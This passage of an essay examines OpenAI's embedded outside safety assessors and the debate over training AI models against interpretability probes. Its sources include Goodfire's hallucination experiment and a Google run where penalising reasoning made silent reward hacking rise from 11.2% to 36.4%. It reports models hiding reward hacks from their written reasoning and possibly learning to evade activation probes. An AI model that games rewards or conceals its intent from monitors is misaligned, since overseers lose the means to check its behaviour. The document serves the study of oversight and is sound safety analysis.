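Goodfire will bring interpretability researchers and its software to OpenAI. OpenAI describes the work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings during the collaboration.

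Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He bases the comparison on the nature of the work and who will use it, but he cites no fee, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI is paying Goodfire. Still, Goodfire's assignment is very different from Transluce's, which is to judge whether OpenAI's tests are good enough and report to the public. Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix problems, which may reduce danger more quickly because the people who receive the findings can change the model. But this gives the public less reason to treat Goodfire as an independent judge, particularly if it later has to assess a training run that it helped to debug.

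The assignment is also the clearest public example so far of Goodfire working on a frontier lab's training runs, which some LessWrong commenters had expected in February. Its stated purpose is safety, and it does not show that the sales they predicted have happened.

Goodfire also has a possible conflict of interest, because OpenAI's rival Anthropic is a shareholder. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down when it showed interest in buying the company, because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable otherwise. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosure would let readers allow for Anthropic's stake, but Anthropic would still own part of a company with access to a competitor's unreleased work. That stake is probably small, so the prospect of more work or a better offer from OpenAI seems a stronger influence on Goodfire,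 and gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI.

### How much the legal form explains

The terms for the other two assessors suggest that an assessor's assignment matters at least as much as its legal form. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the agreed limits. Transluce is also a nonprofit, but its pilot centres on tests that OpenAI has already built.

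Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

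These rights to describe the limits are valuable because without them, a reader could take "we found no evidence" to mean "we were able to look". But they can't supply the missing evidence. Readers who see ten refused requests listed in a report have reason to be suspicious, but they still don't know what is wrong.

OpenAI also sees unfavourable findings before the public does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when a report finds that a safety test doesn't work, because the public might want to know that before OpenAI relies on the test again.

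### The dispute over access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor given a list of approved documents may never learn that an important one is missing, and talking to an engineer is one way to find out.

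OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the programme gives deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

Access to unreleased checkpoints and raw reasoning is more than outside evaluators usually get, and OpenAI appears to have granted it voluntarily. But it is not what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of an industry standard may explain a cautious first pilot, but OpenAI could have let assessors read Slack without one. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but warns that the programme appears to retreat from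 Altman's pledge.

Apollo has since become more critical. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too restrictive for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine training, testing and internal use. If the narrower scope stands, Apollo might find nothing wrong in that part and still be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models work against their developers.

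Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access early in 2027, but they have not settled the details. This will test Transluce's independence, because a harsh report in January could make OpenAI less willing to grant that access. Refusing payment does not protect Transluce from this pressure. The o3 report is some evidence that Transluce will publish bad news anyway. Goodfire faces the same pressure over access and also has investors who need it to grow.

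| | Transluce (nonprofit) | Goodfire (public benefit corporation) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Mostly donations and grants; about 20% earned revenue at the time of its appeal | Mostly venture equity, with some paying customers |
| Scale | $11 million target for one year | $207 million raised since 2024 |
| Who sees the OpenAI results first | OpenAI, which reviews the report before publication | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience |
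| What it can publish | Its own conclusions about released models, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the collaboration progresses |
| Main pressure on independence | Donors' priorities and the need for OpenAI's permission to return | Investors' need for growth and the prospect of more business from OpenAI |

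## Do commercial interpretability tools make AI safer, or mainly more capable?

Goodfire wants developers to use interpretability while they train a model, as well as to inspect it afterwards, an approach it calls "intentional design". Tom McGrath argues for it in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay Goodfire published in the same month as its Series B. He describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which a developer trains a model, tests it, adjusts the data or the rewards, and trains again. The developer finds out what the model learned from the data only after training, and may never find out about things it learned that nobody thought to test for.

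McGrath's example is a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, reinforces whatever helps to predict the text. To see this before it happens, Goodfire gives each sparse-autoencoder feature a score:

score = average over the text of *f* × (*d* · *g*)

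Here *f* and *d* are the feature's strength and pattern, as in the autoencoder's formula, and *g* is the gradient, which measures how small changes in the activations at each point in the text would affect the prediction error. McGrath, who calls the method "somewhat hacky", takes a large score as a sign that training on the text would affect that feature. The maths and pirate features score highly, but so do features for encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

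A developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate-speak. Deleting the pirate direction from each update fails, because training on the text still rewards pirate-speak and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath's principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. One inspiration he cites is preventative steering, which adds the unwanted pattern to the activations during training, so that there is little pressure on the model to learn it, and removes it afterwards.

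He hopes that a language model with a written constitution will eventually monitor each update and select what the trained model should learn from it. This could keep a narrow dataset from making a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For now, Goodfire's techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main published example is more modest than that vision. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce made-up claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. They asked it questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. Prasad and colleagues then trained two probes on the results, one to find where each claim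 starts and ends and one to estimate the probability that it is made up.

When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retraction or correction. Gemma's reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings of how readable and on topic its output is.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, rather than on the model in training, as the copy processes what the trained version wrote. The trained version therefore can't increase its reward just by rearranging its own activations. It has to write something that the original model represents as a good correction.

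The full system produced 58% fewer made-up claims than the original model. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 possible responses and used the reward probes to help choose one. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making up fewer claims in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

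Most of the benefit therefore requires the probes to keep running after training. Gemma without the interpretability-based training, but with the same monitor and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so a customer could get about half the benefit without that training.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 to have Gemini check everything with web searches. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more evasive.

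The monitor still caught only 56% of the trained model's made-up claims, and the system handled 42% of those badly. Prasad and colleagues also used the same Gemini grading process to produce the training labels and to measure the final result. They audited the grades by hand, but any systematic error the audit missed would affect both.

### Why training can use up a check

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them made up, and a probe flags 16 of the 20. The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged, and afterwards the probe flags only two answers.

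If the probe still catches 80% of made-up answers, a count of two means that only two or three remain. But the same count could mean that the model still makes up 20 answers and the probe misses 18 of them because the model has learned to evade it. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a held-out check, such as a person who looks up a random 25 of the answers. That person would find about five made-up answers if the model had learned to evade the probe, and probably one or none if it had improved.

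The main objection to training on interpretability is that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022. Mowshowitz gave the practice its nickname in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), where he argued that developers should train only on what a model produces and never on the methods they use to see how it got there.

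Goodfire's experiment had a held-out check of a sort, because Gemini could search the web. A web search can help establish whether a claim about a court case is true, but not whether a model intends to deceive its developers. The model's internals may be the only place to look for that intent, so losing them as a check would be much more serious.

The experiment was also a less demanding test than it first appears. McGrath reports that the original probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised him. But Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma for good corrections, as scored by other probes, and never trained it for or against the original probe. The reward probes are the better test, and they worked about equally well for choosing corrections whether they were run on the trained model or the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues made that comparison on a single training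 run, and they accept that more training might change the result.

A second objection concerns incentives. Goodfire is paid when customers adopt its tools, whether or not anyone has shown that audits still work afterwards. Customers notice immediately when a model makes up fewer answers, but a weakened audit may go unnoticed for years and harm people who aren't customers.

By July 2026 Goodfire had put its training platform, Silico, into private beta and used it to reproduce the hallucination method, according to *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a LessWrong post. In February McGrath had called the possible solutions to the held-out check problem hypothetical, and wrote that they would need extensive testing before they came near a frontier training run. A private beta isn't a frontier run, so Goodfire hasn't contradicted this, but it has started to distribute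 the method before anyone has settled the problem.

### Nanda's replies

Neel Nanda defends research into training on model internals without endorsing the technique's use on frontier models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training rewards some proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on a model's answers, which can also look good for bad reasons, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow that but forbid training on internals.

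A commenter replied that it matters whether developers still have something to check after training. A developer who trains on a model's answers can still read its written reasoning, and can examine its activations if that reasoning seems unreliable. But if the developer trains on the activations, there is no deeper level left to examine.

Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and breaking one needn't break the rest. If simple probes fail, more complex ones might work, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath proposes a similar division, with tools that need little compute used for training and slower, more thorough ones for the final audit.

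The plan is sensible, but McGrath identifies a weakness in it. The most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one tool might evade several. The plan also requires developers to keep the audit tools out of training even when training with them would improve the product, and nobody can make a customer do that.

Nanda also distinguishes a frozen probe from one that the developer keeps retraining. If a model learns to evade a frozen probe, the developer can probably train a new one afterwards that works. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, the model faces constant pressure to develop activations that no probe can read. Nanda thinks retraining would probably make the technique more effective, which would give companies a reason to choose the more dangerous version.

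Researchers outside Goodfire are considering something similar. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents and rewards its models based partly on an internal signal. The part that reads the signal stays frozen during training, but the paper suggests that future work could update it as the models change.

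Another commenter doubted that freezing a probe offers much protection. He guessed that reinforcement learning would teach a model to avoid many probes at once, including ones not used in its training. But someone later argued in the same thread that reward models, which developers have used for years, often work much like a probe on a model's last layer and don't seem to have ruined interpretability. Nanda replied that somebody should run the experiments, which seems right, since neither side had much evidence beyond intuition.

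He argued that interpretability had not yet proved useful as an audit. In February he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards experimental. This was his most uncomfortable point for the critics, because if the check doesn't work, developers can't lose much when training breaks it.

This argument has weakened since then, because Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that read activations. An audit that is unreliable today may also be worth protecting if researchers expect to improve it.

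### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he defends only a different design, based on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to something in the brain's model of the world, much as a probe-based reward responds to activations.

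He thinks this works because the brain keeps beliefs and desires apart. Wrong predictions change beliefs, while rewards change desires. Feeling bad about a friend's suffering can therefore change what someone wants without directly teaching them to hide the suffering from themselves. In an ordinary language model, the same training can change everything at once.

Byrnes soon found a gap in his own argument. If the system happens to find a way to deceive people without setting off the alarm, the reward will make it more likely to repeat that plan, even though the reward didn't create it. He still considers the design "much less obviously doomed" than training a language model directly against a probe. A commenter suggested confining the reward's effects to the weights that hold a model's desires, but added that such weights may not exist.

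Goodfire's frozen copy provides a little of the separation Byrnes wants, because the reward can't change the activations the probe reads. His correction also applies to the frozen copy. If Gemma wrote a false correction that the frozen copy represented as a good one, training would reinforce it. The frozen copy also reflects how the old model interprets a text, which is adequate for facts the old model knew but may be useless for detecting an intention that only the new model has.

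### Google's training accident

The best recent evidence that training can make a check less reliable comes from a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

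Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone judging the run by the reasoning would have thought it was going well. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

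In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This makes it much more likely that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the other run.

But the accident concerned written reasoning, not activations. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning, but it may need the information in its activations to carry out the hack. Results for written reasoning also vary. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned when training pressure was low, but that more pressure taught them to hide their intent. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (2026) describes earlier research as inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning harder to monitor. Research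 also shows that models can learn to evade activation probes under some kinds of training.

Google's accident therefore shows that the worrying outcome in the 100-answer example can happen in practice, but not how often it would happen with a frozen probe.

### Better products, less danger or faster progress

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that interpretability tools improve products, that they reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and that they speed up AI capabilities. Evidence for one may have very little bearing on the others.

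The claim about products has the best support. The experiment showed a large reduction in hallucinations at a low cost, and Rakuten uses Goodfire's probes. But the experiment covered one fairly small model, and its headline figure depends on extra computation each time the model answers a question.

There is much less evidence that commercial tools reduce catastrophic risk, though some of Goodfire's research is clearly relevant. In May 2026 it published work on how models seem safer in tests when they say they are being tested, and on predicting rare failures with a thirtieth of the usual number of trial runs. Both could help testers find a dangerous model before its release, and Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI could let it apply such methods to a frontier model. But nobody has shown that a startup's tool found a dangerous tendency that ordinary tests had missed. How often a model makes up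 facts about history or law is a poor guide to such tendencies, because a model could be accurate about both and still try to seize power.

The claim about capabilities has some precedents. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts defends the field partly by listing discoveries that led to better models. One is the induction head, a mechanism that helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Its discovery inspired improvements to a rival type of language model, and another discovery improved image models. Potts offers these as evidence that interpretability is useful, but they also support the critics' worry that it makes AI more powerful. None of these discoveries came from Goodfire, and they don't show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of interpretability.

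Goodfire expects its own work to have such effects. McGrath predicts that intentional design will give "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning that developers will get more from the same increase in computing power. Eric Ho wrote in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that the field is about "unlocking the full potential of artificial intelligence" as well as safety. McGrath says that Goodfire isn't trying to build a general superintelligence, but a customer could still use a more efficient training method to build one.

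The hallucination experiment offers little evidence of faster progress. The trained Gemma scored about the same as the original on most standard benchmarks and two points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Many uses are both safety and capability work. A medical model that invents fewer drug interactions is less likely to hurt a patient, and a hospital will also trust it with more work. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both, since a model that exploits flaws in its tests is dangerous and also performs its tasks badly.

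Classifying uses as safety or capabilities also doesn't show which ones endanger the held-out check. Nanda guesses that training a model on its internals to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's language, would do little harm to later audits. He worries more about using the same methods to make a model safe, because training away the signs of reward hacking might also damage developers' ability to detect deception. If he is right, a customer who only wants better performance may harm audits less than one who wants a more honest model, though the first may do more to speed up AI.
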